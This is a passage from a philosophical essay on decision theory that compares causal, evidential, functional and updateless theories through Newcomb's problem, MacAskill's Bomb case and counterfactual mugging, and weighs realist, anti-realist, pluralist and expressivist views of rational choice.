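We could also judge a theory by its long-run performance. Some learning rules provably approach the best possible results, but only if you can try strategies as many times as you like and compare the results you observe. Clifton and DiGiovanni care about outcomes such as whether an intervention on an advanced AI system leads to catastrophe, where people may not get a second attempt.

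A method's past success is a reason to trust it only if whatever made it work will also operate in the next case. Trusting your gut may work well for judging people's characters but badly for picking shares. To tell which of these a new case resembles, you need beliefs about the mechanisms involved. If you justify those beliefs by the record of the method that produced them, the same question arises about that record, and so on without end.

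Finally, people sometimes say that a theory "wins" when it recommends what they already thought was right. For instance, someone might favour CDT because it recommends refusing to pay in a certain blackmail case. Clifton and DiGiovanni answer that this intuition isn't a measure of performance. Anyone who judges acts by their consequences needs a reason to think that refusing has better consequences, and CDT and EDT may differ on whether it does.

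They conclude that we also need principles we accept for reasons other than their results. One of their examples is Occam's razor, which gives less weight to hypotheses that posit more entities or more complicated laws. They say we can accept this without believing that one set of principles is objectively correct. People can reflect on which principles they find compelling, as they do in ethics.

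A forum writer reached a related conclusion about coherence while trying to map the whole range of decision theories. The writer classified them by how they score a gamble, what they have the agent suppose when she evaluates an act, and how they relate earlier choices to later ones. The writer hoped to find combinations that are consistent everywhere, but every result depended on what one demands of the agent and which environments she will meet. For example, an agent who gives extra weight to a gamble's worst outcomes, and applies this rule afresh whenever she learns something, may overturn a plan she made earlier. She can prevent this particular failure by committing herself to the plan, but then she must sometimes carry out a plan she would now like to change.

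### Putting success first

The best way to defend performance as a standard is to accept that it is a substantive principle and argue that it is a good one. Greene calls theories that do this *success-first*, because they start from the connection between rationality and success instead of a particular account of expected utility. A success-first decision theorist invents rules and then tests them, much as a pharmaceutical researcher tests drugs. Greene finds the idea in earlier philosophers such as David Gauthier, who held that a disposition to choose is rational if the person who has it can expect at least as much utility as she would with any other.

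Rob Bensinger, who defends FDT and UDT, places MIRI's work in this tradition. He thinks those theories also make the standard more credible. When CDT and EDT were the only candidates, each did better than the other in some problems, so it was hard to argue that we should choose the more successful one. UDT has a strong claim to outperform both, to the extent that any theory can. Its followers get the million in Newcomb's problem whether or not the boxes are transparent.

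They also do well in Weatherson's game. An agent who ranks whole policies chooses always saying "Up", which averages 127, over saying "Up" on heads and "Down" on tails, which averages 42. If the prize of 400 drops to 50, always saying "Up" averages only 39.5, so she switches. The other two theories ignored the size of this prize because it was irrelevant to the choice on tails, but it matters to someone choosing a plan for both sides of the coin. Weatherson allows that his argument does not count against theories like Levinstein and Soares's, though he thinks there are other objections to them.

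Bensinger's second argument is that CDT fails by its own standard, because it tells anyone who expects to meet predictors to adopt a different rule, and a strange one. Suppose a causal decision theorist switches to this rule at the age of 20, and later has to decide whether to join a group of voters who will succeed only if they all reason alike. She will cooperate with people whose thinking resembles hers because of a summer they spent together after she turned 20, but she won't count a resemblance that comes from growing up in the same house. Bensinger sees no principled reason for a cutoff at that date, and concludes that it only reflects the flawed theory she started with.

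A causal decision theorist does have a reason for the date, since she can't influence anything that happened before she changed. She can also accept most of the success-first view's claims about success. As *Why one-box?* points out, a two-boxer can agree that rationality is about winning and that winning means ending up with the most utility. She can also agree that one-boxing is the best disposition to have, but deny that it is the best thing to do once the predictor has filled the boxes. If she binds herself to one-boxing beforehand, then, as Schwarz says of such cases, her future self no longer makes a decision and simply carries out the plan. The plan's success is then evidence that adopting it was wise, which is consistent with CDT.

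Still, performance can rule out some theories. Suppose a student refuses to study because she reasons that, whether she passes or fails, not studying is better. She does worse than a student who studies, whether we compare actual students, imagine a miracle changing her choice, or imagine that her character had been set differently in advance. A theory that recommends her reasoning therefore can't be defended by pointing out that "better" is ambiguous.

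Seeing which theory does better is also a reasonable standard for someone designing an agent, or settling her own policy, before any predictor has examined the agent. In Newcomb's problem, CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend the one-boxing design. To choose a whole policy this way, she needs to estimate which problems will come up. If her estimate is right and the payoffs depend only on the policy, a rule that selects the policy with the highest average payoff will do best almost by definition.

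The standard is least helpful to someone who is already standing in front of the boxes without a plan. She can look up how much everyone before her won, but one-boxers and two-boxers would both have predicted those figures, so she has to decide for herself whether they are a reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

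## Is there a fact about which decision theory is correct?

Realists about decision theory think either the one-boxer or the two-boxer is making a mistake. It is harder to say what the mistake is about, partly because people who argue over decision theories are often answering different questions.

### The standard and the method

A *criterion of rightness* is the standard that makes a choice rational, whether or not anyone reasons by it. A *decision procedure* is the method an agent actually uses to choose. William MacAskill explains the difference with chess in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (September 2019). A player wins by checkmating her opponent, but she will play badly if she thinks only about checkmate. She does better with rules of thumb, such as valuing a rook above a bishop. Similarly, a utilitarian can believe that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing,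 and still advise people to follow a rule like "almost never lie" instead of working out the consequences each time.

A choice can meet the standard without having the best result. Spencer (2019), in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, describes three closed boxes. The middle box contains $9. One of the outer boxes contains $10 and the other is empty, but you don't know which. Taking the box with $10 would have the best result, but it is rational to take the middle one, since $9 for certain is better than an even chance of $10. CDT and its rivals disagree about what makes a choice rational in this sense.

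In a forum discussion in November 2019, Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, argued that philosophers and AI safety researchers often mean different things by "CDT". Most philosophers mean the claim that a choice is rational only if it has the best expected effects, while AI safety researchers often mean an algorithm that picks such choices. Garfinkel leans towards CDT as a criterion of rational choice, but he opposes building AI systems that always choose as it recommends. He knew of no CDT supporter who wanted to build them, though he said he knew only a few supporters.

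His position is consistent because building a program is an act with its own effects. Before the prediction, a causal decision theorist can think it rational to build a one-boxer, or to turn herself into one, and also think that taking one box will be irrational when the time comes.

MacAskill recommends a *global* version of CDT, which applies the same standard to acts, characters, rules and anything else we can evaluate. On this view, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, since other people can often tell what sort of person you are. He denies that this makes anything both rational and irrational, because it is the act of cooperating that is irrational and the disposition leading to it that is rational.

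Much of the argument about Newcomb's problem therefore disappears. Two people may agree about which program to build and how to train themselves, and disagree only about whether the resulting agent is rational when she leaves the $1,000.

MacAskill suspects Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly asking which procedure would bring an agent the most utility over her life. If so, FDT does not compete with CDT and EDT as a criterion of rational choice. It would also be a poor answer to their question, because no human brain could do the calculations any of these theories requires, and people do better with simple rules. Rob Bensinger, who took the other side in the discussion with Garfinkel, replied that MIRI's researchers care mainly about the criterion. He said the word "functional" in the theory's name reflects this, since the theory concerns which acts an agent outputs, not how she computes them.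 On his reading, there is still a dispute over whether an act can be rational because it belongs to a good policy.

In *Decision Theory and Rationality*, José Luis Bermúdez argues that a theory can serve as a standard for assessing choices only if people can also use it to guide their choices. Buchak (2009), in a review of the book, finds this hard to square with the rest of it, where the assessor draws on facts that the agent can't use. She thinks it more plausible that we can use a theory to assess a choice even if it doesn't help the person making it. For example, we can criticise someone for setting up her decision badly, even if no decision theory could have helped her to set it up.

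### The successor that CDT recommends

Suppose a follower of CDT can rewrite her own decision procedure. By her standard, she should install whichever replacement has the best expected effects. This replacement is known as *son-of-CDT*. It is not FDT, because rewriting her procedure cannot affect a prediction somebody has already made.

Garfinkel points out that it also matters whose decision procedure an agent is choosing. Suppose she is building two identical AI systems that will play the twin prisoner's dilemma against each other, and she wants both to do well. CDT recommends building cooperators, which get $1,000,000 each instead of $1,000. If she is instead one of the twins and can rewrite only herself, CDT recommends that she rewrite herself to defect, because nothing she does to herself will change her twin.

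| What the agent is choosing | What CDT recommends |
|---|---|
| How many boxes to take, after the prediction | Both |
| Her own procedure, before the predictor examines her | One that takes one box |
| Her own procedure, after the predictor has examined her | One that takes both boxes |
| The procedure of two twins she is building | One that cooperates |
| Her own procedure, when her twin already exists | One that defects |

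In Bensinger's example of a voter who changes her rule at 20, the new rule takes into account any resemblance to other voters that arises after that. Garfinkel doubts that CDT would recommend such a rule, because changing only herself wouldn't cause the vote to go better. He seems to be right about most resemblances. If the voters think alike because they all read the same book last week, her rule has no effect on the others, and her later self should ignore the resemblance. But if the others pick up her way of thinking from her, her choice of rule affects how they vote.

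Bensinger thinks son-of-CDT has the disadvantages of both CDT and FDT. It wins less than FDT, and it sometimes recommends an act that is certain to leave its user worse off than another act would. Avoiding such acts was supposed to be the attraction of CDT. He asks why someone who has already moved from CDT to son-of-CDT would not switch to UDT instead.

### Bomb

MacAskill's case *Bomb* shows how bad such an act can be. You face two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left contains a live bomb that will slowly burn you to death if you take it. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of you to find out which box you would take, and put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted Right. She makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying that she predicted Right, and so put the bomb in Left. You have a happy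 life, you are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking Left, because if your decision procedure were to output "Left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it, and there would be no bomb.

As a policy, taking Left is an excellent bet. It carries a 10⁻²⁴ chance of burning to death and otherwise costs nothing, while a policy of taking Right costs $100. If burning to death is as bad for you as losing $10 million, the policy of taking Left costs you an average of 10⁻¹⁷ dollars. It remains the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. But once you have read the note, you are choosing between losing $100 and burning to death.

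MacAskill concludes that FDT violates a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. Under this principle, if you are certain which state you are in and what each act will bring you, you should choose the act with the most utility. Some would object that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact. He answers that you treat as certain whatever you count as evidence, and that a similar principle for near certainty would do just as well.

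Abram Demski, who worked at MIRI, replied in the comments that the complaint is like that of a gambler who accepts a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and calls the bet irrational. Demski judges a policy by the probabilities that define the problem, before anyone reads the note. He also thinks that any description of a decision problem should include how agents come to be in it. The process in Bomb hardly ever puts a person who would take Left in front of a bomb.

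But the comparison with the gambler is imperfect, because a gambler who has lost can't take back his stake, while you can still take Right and live.

MacAskill also objects to the standard itself. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. Avocado is the better choice by your earlier probabilities, but you should obviously take hummus. Demski replies that he uses the earlier probabilities to rank *policies*, and that the best policy was to take whichever sandwich you turned out to prefer. In cases like this, ranking policies leads to the same choice as using all your evidence. The choices can differ when what you would do in one situation affects what happens in another, such as when someone predicts your choices.

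Another commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* noticed that the description leaves out what the simulated person sees. If she sees an empty Left box, she takes it, so the predictor will leave Left empty unless she makes a mistake. What you would do on seeing a bomb doesn't affect that, so UDT recommends taking Right. The theories conflict only if the simulated person also sees a bomb, and then you can't tell whether you are her or the real person. If you care only about yourself, you should still take Right, which saves your life if you are real and makes no difference to you if you are simulated. UDT's advice to take Left makes sense only if you also care about the other version of you.

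### Does FDT give definite advice?

In his other objections, MacAskill questions whether FDT has definite implications, which it would need to be the correct criterion. Suppose a predictor knows only that Scottish people tend to take one box and English people tend to take both. Her forecasts are better than chance, so there is a Newcomb problem if the prizes are large enough, but she isn't running anything like your algorithm. On the most natural interpretation, FDT then recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory's motivation, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made her forecasts. Demski suggested that the theory's supporters could accept two-boxing here.

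Suppose a physical process inclines you towards one-boxing and also leads to money in the opaque box. If the process fills the box directly, FDT treats the connection as a mere correlation. If somebody instead looks at the process, predicts your choice and fills the box accordingly, FDT presumably recommends one-boxing. We can imagine a series of cases between these two, in which the person filling the box understands less and less of what she is doing. FDT's recommendation has to switch somewhere in the series, although nothing important seems to change at that point.

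MacAskill's deepest worry is that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means "negative" there too, the calculator computes different answers from ours, but if it means "positive", it computes the same answers in a different notation. Nothing inside the machine determines which is true. If the same goes for a predictor's simulation of you, then whether she ran your algorithm depends on how we choose to interpret the simulation, and so does FDT's advice.

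Demski accepts that FDT is vague, and says this was partly deliberate because the name was meant to cover a family of theories. He points out that UDT is precise in single-player games, where it recommends the policy with the highest expected utility according to its own prior. He also thinks other decision theories face similar problems when they apply to agents that are computer programs.

### Theories that advise adopting another

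Garfinkel appeals to a principle much like Guaranteed Payoffs, which he calls "don't make things worse". It holds that a decision is not rational if it will definitely make things worse. FDT and UDT violate this principle in Bomb, and he counts this heavily against them as criteria. But CDT is *self-effacing*, which means that it sometimes advises people to follow a different procedure. He sets out the argument that this refutes it:

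1. Over their lifetimes, agents who use CDT as their procedure get less expected utility than agents who use certain other procedures.
2. Agents should use whichever procedure will get them the most expected utility.
3. So agents should not use CDT as their procedure.
4. If agents should not use a procedure, the corresponding criterion of rightness is false.
5. So CDT is false as a criterion.

He rejects step 4. If calculating the consequences of every promise makes people less trustworthy, utilitarianism implies that they should stop calculating, but few philosophers think this shows that utilitarianism is false. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a theory of rationality could likewise be correct even if it implied that we should believe a different one.

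Garfinkel changes the bomb case to show why he weighs the two considerations as he does. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in a transparent box if he expects you to open it, and a bomb if he expects you not to. The predictor is wrong about once in a trillion times. Before the prediction, you can take a pill that will make you open the box whatever you see in it. Taking the pill looks rational, despite the tiny chance that it will make you blow yourself up, but opening the box when you can see the bomb looks deeply irrational. Garfinkel doesn't find it strange that it can be rational to commit yourself to an irrational act.

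Another participant doubted that the intuition was so precise. "A rational person would not take a decision that will definitely make things worse" also sounds plausible, but it is about what sort of person to be, and by CDT's own standard it is sometimes best to be a person who breaks this rule. If the intuition covers people and policies as well as acts, it only partly supports CDT. Garfinkel answered that his intuition was about acts, and that he wasn't sure people could do more than report their intuitions.

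Bensinger asks what could make a principle like "don't make things worse" correct. He imagines pairs of alien species who disagree. If they disagree about whether carbon atoms have six protons, we can look at carbon atoms; if about whether pawns can move backwards in chess, we can consult the rules; and if about whether suffering is valuable in itself, we can ask what a particular species cares about. He finds nothing comparable that would make "don't make things worse" correct. He thinks following the principle does not get people more of what they want. People might value following it for its own sake, but he doubts that they value it enough to outweigh what they lose. He would accept "we don't know yet" as a temporary answer.

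Bensinger's standard is that the best decision theory is the one that gets people the most utility. This standard has the circularity that Oesterheld pointed out. Garfinkel says that whether son-of-CDT or FDT gets more expected utility depends on whether we calculate expected utility causally or the way FDT does.

### Reasons for choice and reasons for belief

All of this assumes that there is a correct criterion to find. Garfinkel notes that if anti-realism is true, no criterion is correct, including CDT and UDT, and academic decision theorists are debating a question that has no answer. He takes this possibility seriously, and the other participant thought the conflict between attractive principles made it likely. There is a similar conflict in voting theory, where Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, and we don't conclude that one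 system must still be the true one.

Garfinkel replied that we can often drop one of our expectations instead. Someone who believes that a politician is incompetent and that he is successfully carrying out a secret long-term plan should give up one of these beliefs, not conclude that he doesn't exist. The other participant pointed out that we have separate evidence that the politician exists. "Rational" might stand for a jumble of fifteen overlapping things that usually occur together, but not in strange cases.

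So the realist needs a separate reason to think that there are facts about rational choice. One common argument starts from belief:

1. Some beliefs are unreasonable given the evidence. Someone who has watched a coin land heads 900 times in 1,000 tosses and is still sure that it is fair is making a mistake.
2. She may agree with us about every toss. Her mistake is about what the tosses support.
3. So there are facts about what we have reason to believe, and observation alone doesn't settle them.
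4. The usual objections to facts about rational choice are that nobody can observe them, that they don't cause anything, and that people disagree about them. These apply just as well to facts about what we have reason to believe.
5. So it is arbitrary to accept facts about reasons for belief and reject facts about reasons for choice.

An anti-realist could deny step 3, but then she can't easily claim that her arguments give everyone a reason to believe anti-realism. She may do better to attack step 4. We can check a method of forming beliefs by how often it produces true ones, and people generally agree about what would make the belief that it is raining true. But people disagree about what would make a choice in Newcomb's problem successful.

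The realist can answer that truth doesn't always provide a test. It seems unreasonable to believe that the universe began five minutes ago, complete with false memories, although this hypothesis predicts everything we observe. If there is a fact about whether that belief is reasonable, there could also be one about how many boxes to take. The anti-realist may say that we reject the hypothesis only because of standards we happen to accept, much as Clifton and DiGiovanni accept Occam's razor without claiming that it is objectively correct. This reply is coherent, but it extends anti-realism from rational choice to much of rational belief.

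### Programming languages and chemistry

The post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* argues that asking which decision theory is correct is more like asking which programming language is best than like asking for the chemical structure of benzene. Computer scientists have several formal models of computation and use whichever suits the problem, without wondering which is true. The post considers decision theories similar, because one can be "better" than another in many different senses. Once someone specifies exactly what she wants from a decision theory, the answer often follows from the definition, leaving nothing to debate.

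A realist can object that she never defined the correct theory as the one with the best results in any of these senses. She claims that some choices are irrational, and listing other things we might have meant doesn't show that her claim is empty. The author says that the argument against a further fact is only a strong initial case, and that anyone who believes in such a fact should provide evidence of it.

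A commenter compared decision theory to the study of materials before modern chemistry. People then had the classical elements, metalworking, distillation, cooking and alchemy, each useful for some purposes, and they might well have concluded that no way of thinking about materials was best. Chemists later discovered elements and molecules, which gave a far more accurate and useful account than anything before. Decision theory has made similar discoveries, including probability theory, expected utility and the Nash equilibrium. The commenter expects more because the field is still so confused and has made so much progress recently.

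Another commenter answered that this comparison works only if the aim is to build useful agents or make good predictions. Much of the debate has a different aim. When people argue that we should cooperate with distant parts of the multiverse because EDT is correct, they seem to be making a claim about rationality rather than recommending a tool.

Chemistry also differs from decision theory in that a chemist could settle a disagreement with an alchemist by showing him what happened in the flask. A new idea in decision theory might be as powerful as those in chemistry, and might even persuade everyone, but it wouldn't do so by showing what happens, because the one-boxer and the two-boxer already agree about that in every case.

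One participant thought the comparison with models of computation helps the realist, because mathematicians can prove that some models are more powerful than others. For example, a Turing machine can do everything a finite automaton can, and more. But such proofs rely on an agreed definition of "more powerful", and we would first need an agreed definition of "better" to prove that one decision theory is better than another.

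### More than one correct theory

Pluralists fall between the two camps. Bales's *Decision-Theoretic Pluralism* argues that it is sometimes indeterminate which choices are rationally permissible, and that CDT and EDT each correspond to one way of making "rationally permissible" precise. Similarly, a ripe tomato is red on every way of making "red" precise, but a patch of paint between red and orange is red on only some of them, and no further fact about the paint settles which is right.

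If Newcomb's problem is like the patch of paint, one-boxing is permissible on EDT's way of making "rational" precise and two-boxing is permissible on CDT's, but neither is permissible on both. The student who refuses to study because she will be better off not studying whether she passes or fails is more like the tomato, since her choice is irrational on both theories. A pluralist can therefore say that there are facts about rational choice, but that they don't settle every problem.

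An agent who accepts pluralism about decision theory still has to choose between one box and two, but she can rule out some options. Suppose she can take both boxes with either hand, and that using her left hand is evidence that she has a disease but doesn't cause it. CDT ranks the two hands equally. EDT ranks taking one box highest, and taking both with her right hand above taking both with her left. She therefore has no reason to take both with her left hand. That leaves taking one box and taking both with her right hand, and pluralism doesn't determine which she should choose.

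Spencer defends a different kind of pluralism, on which neither CDT nor EDT is right about every problem. He rejects EDT because he thinks it is irrational to take one box in Newcomb's problem. He rejects CDT because of a case like the following. You can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two closed boxes. A reliable predictor wants to frustrate you. If he expected you to take a box, he left it empty and put $100 in the other. If he expected you to take the envelope, he put $50 in each box. Whatever you believe about his prediction, the causal values of the boxes add up to $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more, and CDT never recommends the envelope. But if you take a box, it will probably be empty. Spencer thinks you are rationally required to take the envelope.

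Spencer goes further with a game in which a predictor who wants you to lose has put $100 in either a white box or a black box and nothing in the other. You get the contents of the box you point to, plus $5 if you point with your right hand. The predictor foresees 90 per cent of right-handed choices but only 50 per cent of left-handed ones, so pointing with your left hand gets you $50 on average, compared with $15 for your right. Yet whichever box you point to, pointing to it with your right hand would have got you $5 more. Spencer thinks you may use your left hand. But if the black box is no longer an option, he thinks you must point to the white one with your right hand, for the same reason that you must take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

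If Spencer is right about both cases, pointing to the white box with your left hand is permissible when you could have chosen the black one and impermissible when you couldn't. A theory that scores each act independently of the alternatives, as EDT and CDT both do, cannot produce this result. Spencer concludes that different quantities make choices rational on different occasions, and that the relevant quantity on each occasion is the best one that can guide the agent. This is a realist view because it implies that each problem has a correct choice, even though no single formula identifies that choice in every problem. It will not persuade an evidential decision theorist, who uses her left hand in both cases and so has no difference between them to explain.

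### Calling a choice rational

Allan Gibbard, who helped to formulate CDT, holds in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that someone who calls a choice rational is expressing her acceptance of norms that permit it, rather than describing the choice. Philosophers call this kind of view *expressivism*.

Expressivism explains how two people can agree on every ordinary fact about Newcomb's problem and still disagree about what to do. The two-boxer accepts a norm that requires taking the extra $1,000, and the one-boxer accepts a norm that forbids it. Each is expressing her norm rather than reporting that she accepts it, since both reports could be true and there would be no disagreement. They disagree as two people do when one wants the window open and the other wants it shut, except that each also asks the other to share her norm.

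The standard difficulty is that people use "rational" in sentences where they don't endorse anything. Someone who says "If two-boxing is rational, it can still be rational to build a one-boxer" hasn't endorsed two-boxing. Gibbard's solution is to pair each way the world might be with a complete set of norms. A judgement about rationality rules out some of these pairs. The sentence about building a one-boxer rules out pairs whose norms permit two-boxing but never permit building a one-boxer, and leaves open whether two-boxing is rational. Critics have disputed whether this explains why some judgements are inconsistent with one another or only keeps track of which ones are.

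An expressivist can take a side in decision theory. Gibbard, an expressivist, defended two-boxing. Expressivists can even say that it is *true* that two-boxing is rational, if calling a claim true is only a way of endorsing it. They are then hard to tell apart from realists by what they say about the boxes, but the two sides explain these claims differently. Expressivists start with people's acceptance of norms, while realists start with a fact that some people have recognised.

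### What persistent disagreement shows

Philosophers haven't reached a consensus on Newcomb's problem after half a century of argument. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, about 30 per cent favoured neither answer, and about 56 per cent of the rest were two-boxers. Nozick reported an almost even split in 1969, but it was among his own acquaintances and students, so we can't measure a trend.

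Anti-realists can easily explain why people still disagree about which decision theory is correct, since on their view there is no fact to discover. But realists can explain it too, because people may disagree about a factual question for a very long time when they have no decisive evidence.

Each side can also explain why the other goes wrong. Bensinger thinks two-boxing appeals to people because they imagine themselves as free agents outside the physical world, who can change course at the last moment and benefit from it. According to him, critics of FDT think its followers are like superstitious people who believe they can influence distant things without touching them. Either explanation might be right, but people who find one convincing have usually already chosen a side.

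The disagreement also follows professional lines. MacAskill wrote his critique because many people in the online rationalist community took FDT very seriously while academic decision theorists did not. Wolfgang Schwarz published his referee's report as *On Functional Decision Theory*, partly to explain why the theory has trouble gaining support among philosophers, a question he separates from whether it is wrong. Bensinger thinks that a background in computer science makes it easier to see a decision as the output of a rule. If people's answers depend so much on their training, both sides should be less confident in what seems obvious to them. The influence of training doesn't show that there is no fact about which theory is correct, since training also affects what people believe about history and medicine.

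The survey figures may also exaggerate the disagreement about criteria of rightness. Someone who says she would take one box might mean that this is the rational act, or that she would like to be the kind of person who does it. A causal decision theorist can agree with the second claim. To measure disagreement about the criterion, a survey would have to ask what is rational for someone who never had a chance to prepare and can already see the bomb.

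## Can the choice between decision theories be a choice of values?

Someone who would rather visit Cardiff than Bangkok and someone who would rather visit Bangkok don't need to find out which of them is wrong. Perhaps one-boxers and two-boxers don't either. Call this the *values thesis*. It makes two claims:

1. When two people agree about the ordinary facts but choose differently because they follow different decision theories, they want different things, and this explains their choices.
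2. Neither is mistaken in wanting what she wants.

Minimal decision theory already does not address which desires are appropriate, so the first claim is the controversial one. The first claim also distinguishes the thesis from expressivism about rationality, since two people can want exactly the same things and still accept different norms for pursuing them.

Newcomb's problem seems to refute the first claim immediately, because its description says that you want only money. A supporter can reply that "only money" leaves something open, or that real people who answer the question want other things too. Either way, she has to say what else they want. There are three candidates:

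- They may care how an outcome comes about, as well as what it is.
- They may care about what happens to copies of themselves, or in branches of reality that they will never see.
- They may care about following a particular rule of choice for its own sake.

### A bonus for leaving the $1,000

A commenter on *Decision Theory Anti-realism* argues that people can have preferences about the decision process itself, such as how risky a decision is or how complicated the method is. The man who traded one vehicle for another until he was $15 poorer made no mistake if driving all three was worth more than that to him. A one-boxer might likewise dislike the greed of taking both boxes.

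The following test of this idea does not come from the literature. Give a causal decision theorist a bonus for taking one box, a feeling of satisfaction worth b dollars to her. If her credence that the opaque box is full is p, taking one box is now worth

p × $1,000,000 + b,

and taking both is still worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. She takes one box if b is more than $1,000. With a bonus of $5,000, she does exactly what EDT recommends in the usual problem.

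She stops doing so when the predictor gets worse. If he is right with probability a, EDT values one-boxing above two-boxing by

(2a − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000.

This is negative when his accuracy is below 50.05 per cent, so at 50 per cent a follower of EDT takes both boxes. The causal decision theorist still gets her $5,000 worth of satisfaction from taking one, so she takes one. To match EDT at every accuracy, and for any amount in the visible box, her bonus would have to be (2a − 1) × $1,000,000:

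| Predictor's accuracy | Bonus that matches EDT |
|---|---|
| 99 per cent | $980,000 |
| 60 per cent | $200,000 |
| 50.05 per cent | $1,000 |
| 50 per cent | $0 |

The bonus would also have to double if the prize doubled, and disappear if the boxes were transparent, because EDT then recommends taking both. A dislike of greed wouldn't change in these ways, since someone who finds it greedy to take the extra $1,000 will presumably find it greedy whether or not the predictor is accurate. The required bonus is the difference that one-boxing makes to the conditional probability of a full box, multiplied by the prize, so adding it moves EDT's calculation from the decision rule into the utilities.

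A supporter of the values thesis could reply that many desires depend on evidence. For example, you want to carry an umbrella only if you think it might rain. But this desire comes from a fixed desire to stay dry and a credence about the weather. The fixed desire behind the bonus would have to be a desire for money, and CDT doesn't turn a desire for money into a preference for taking one box.

Alternatively, the causal decision theorist might want her acts to be good news, and want this for its own sake. That desire is possible, but followers of EDT don't need to have it. Suppose the predictor does no better than chance, and she can buy a pill that will make her believe he is right 99 per cent of the time. If she wants her acts to be good news, the pill is worth a lot to her, but a follower of EDT who wants only money has no reason to buy it, since taking it is no evidence that the box is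 full.

Imitation fails in the other direction too. At 99 per cent accuracy, a follower of EDT would take both boxes if she got a bonus of more than $979,000 for doing so. But with that bonus, she would also refuse $500,000 to leave the visible box behind when there was no predictor, whereas a causal decision theorist without the bonus would accept.

Some people may take one box because of how they like to get their money, and we could identify them by watching them play other games. But that preference doesn't explain the disagreement between EDT and CDT.

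### Paying for the other side of the coin

The second version does better with the dispute over updating. Counterfactual mugging comes from a forum post by Vladimir Nesov, *Counterfactual Mugging*, which uses larger sums than the version in *UDT1.01*. On tails the predictor asks you for $100, and on heads he pays you $10,000 if you would have paid on tails. In advance, a policy of paying is worth

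½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950.

Once the coin has landed tails, CDT and EDT recommend keeping the $100.

Now suppose that someone still cares about what happens on heads, although she knows that the coin landed tails. She gives the heads branch a weight of w and the tails branch a weight of 1 − w. If her paying guarantees that the predictor would have foreseen it, she should pay when

w × $10,000 > (1 − w) × $100,

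which holds when w is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent.

Unlike the bonus, this concern can stay fixed while the problem changes. Say she weights the branches equally. If the prize on heads drops to $50, she refuses to pay, though her weights haven't changed. If she learns that the predictor only guesses, she also refuses, because her paying no longer goes with a payment on heads. Her choices change because her beliefs do, just as someone who always wants to stay dry leaves her umbrella at home when she expects no rain.

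The forum post *UDT agents as deontologists* (2010) describes the usual picture of an updateless agent in similar terms. The agent cares about each possible world according to how probable that world seemed to the people who built the agent, and it never comes to care more about the world that turns out to be actual. On this picture, people who pay differ from people who refuse in that they care about both outcomes of the coin flip, not only the one that occurred.

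However, concern for the heads branch is not enough. Let d be the amount by which the probability of a payment on heads is higher if she supposes that she pays than if she supposes that she refuses. The condition for paying is then

w × d × $10,000 > (1 − w) × $100.

With equal weights, d must be more than 0.01. In CDT d is zero, because handing over $100 after the toss has no effect on what the predictor did or would have done. So a causal decision theorist will refuse however much she cares about the heads branch, unless she cares about nothing else, in which case she is indifferent. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) likewise concludes that preferences about counterfactual worlds can make followers of EDT or TDT behave updatelessly, but not orthodox followers of CDT.

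Both ingredients appear in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, where Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short computer program. The program runs twice, once for each side of the coin, and the agent values both runs equally. The agent must then judge whether choosing to pay makes the predictor's subroutine sufficiently more likely to forecast payment. The equal weighting is a preference, but the judgement about the subroutine is not, and a causal decision theorist would reject that judgement whatever her preferences.

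Unlike making a commitment in advance, this version has the advantage of also giving a reason to pay to someone who has never thought about such cases. But *Disentangling four motivations* adds that she needs enough credence that there is a world in which she started out on the other side of the coin. If she pays because she believes in that world, a metaphysical belief is part of her reason, and the post concedes in a footnote that one could question whether this counts as caring about *counterfactual* worlds.

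The post also treats preferences about impossible worlds as nonsensical, so this concern gives you no reason to pay in the version with a digit of pi once you know that the digit is even. A commenter suggests a way around this with three hypothetical agents. The first knows that the digit is odd, the second "knows" that it is even, and the third hasn't worked it out. The first agent can say that the second doesn't exist. But the third can't rule the second out, and the first should take the third into account, so the first could have an indirect reason to consider the second.

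It isn't clear who benefits if you pay after working out the digit. You do what an ignorant version of yourself would have wanted, but nobody in any possible world gets the $10,000. Paying looks more like loyalty to a plan than concern for anyone in another branch.

### Caring about a copy

A causal decision theorist who cares about her copies may choose differently when her acts affect them. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs you $1,000 and gives your twin an extra $1,000,000, whatever your twin does. So CDT recommends cooperating if you value each dollar your twin gets at more than a tenth of a cent. You don't have to believe that you and your twin are the same agent, or that your choice affects your twin's choice.

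Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, explains why identity need not matter here. Decision theory requires agents to care about outcomes, but not to live to experience them. People make sensible decisions on their deathbeds, for example. Price imagines making a choice that will affect the happiness of several children, then learning that he will be reincarnated as one of them. He might start to favour that child, but rationality doesn't require it, because he should act on what matters to him now. Likewise, how much you care about your twin's money affects your choice directly, but whether your twin is you affects it only if you want it to.

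But the original problem assumes that each twin wants only her own winnings, and CDT and FDT still disagree about it. Concern for copies helps even less in Newcomb's problem, where a copy in the predictor's head wins nothing. The forum critic who invented genetic decision theory suggested that a causal decision theorist may not care about this copy. But she could care deeply about it and still take both boxes, because she calculates that she has no influence over it. Her supposition rule explains her choice whether or not she cares about the copy.

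### Probabilities as measures of caring

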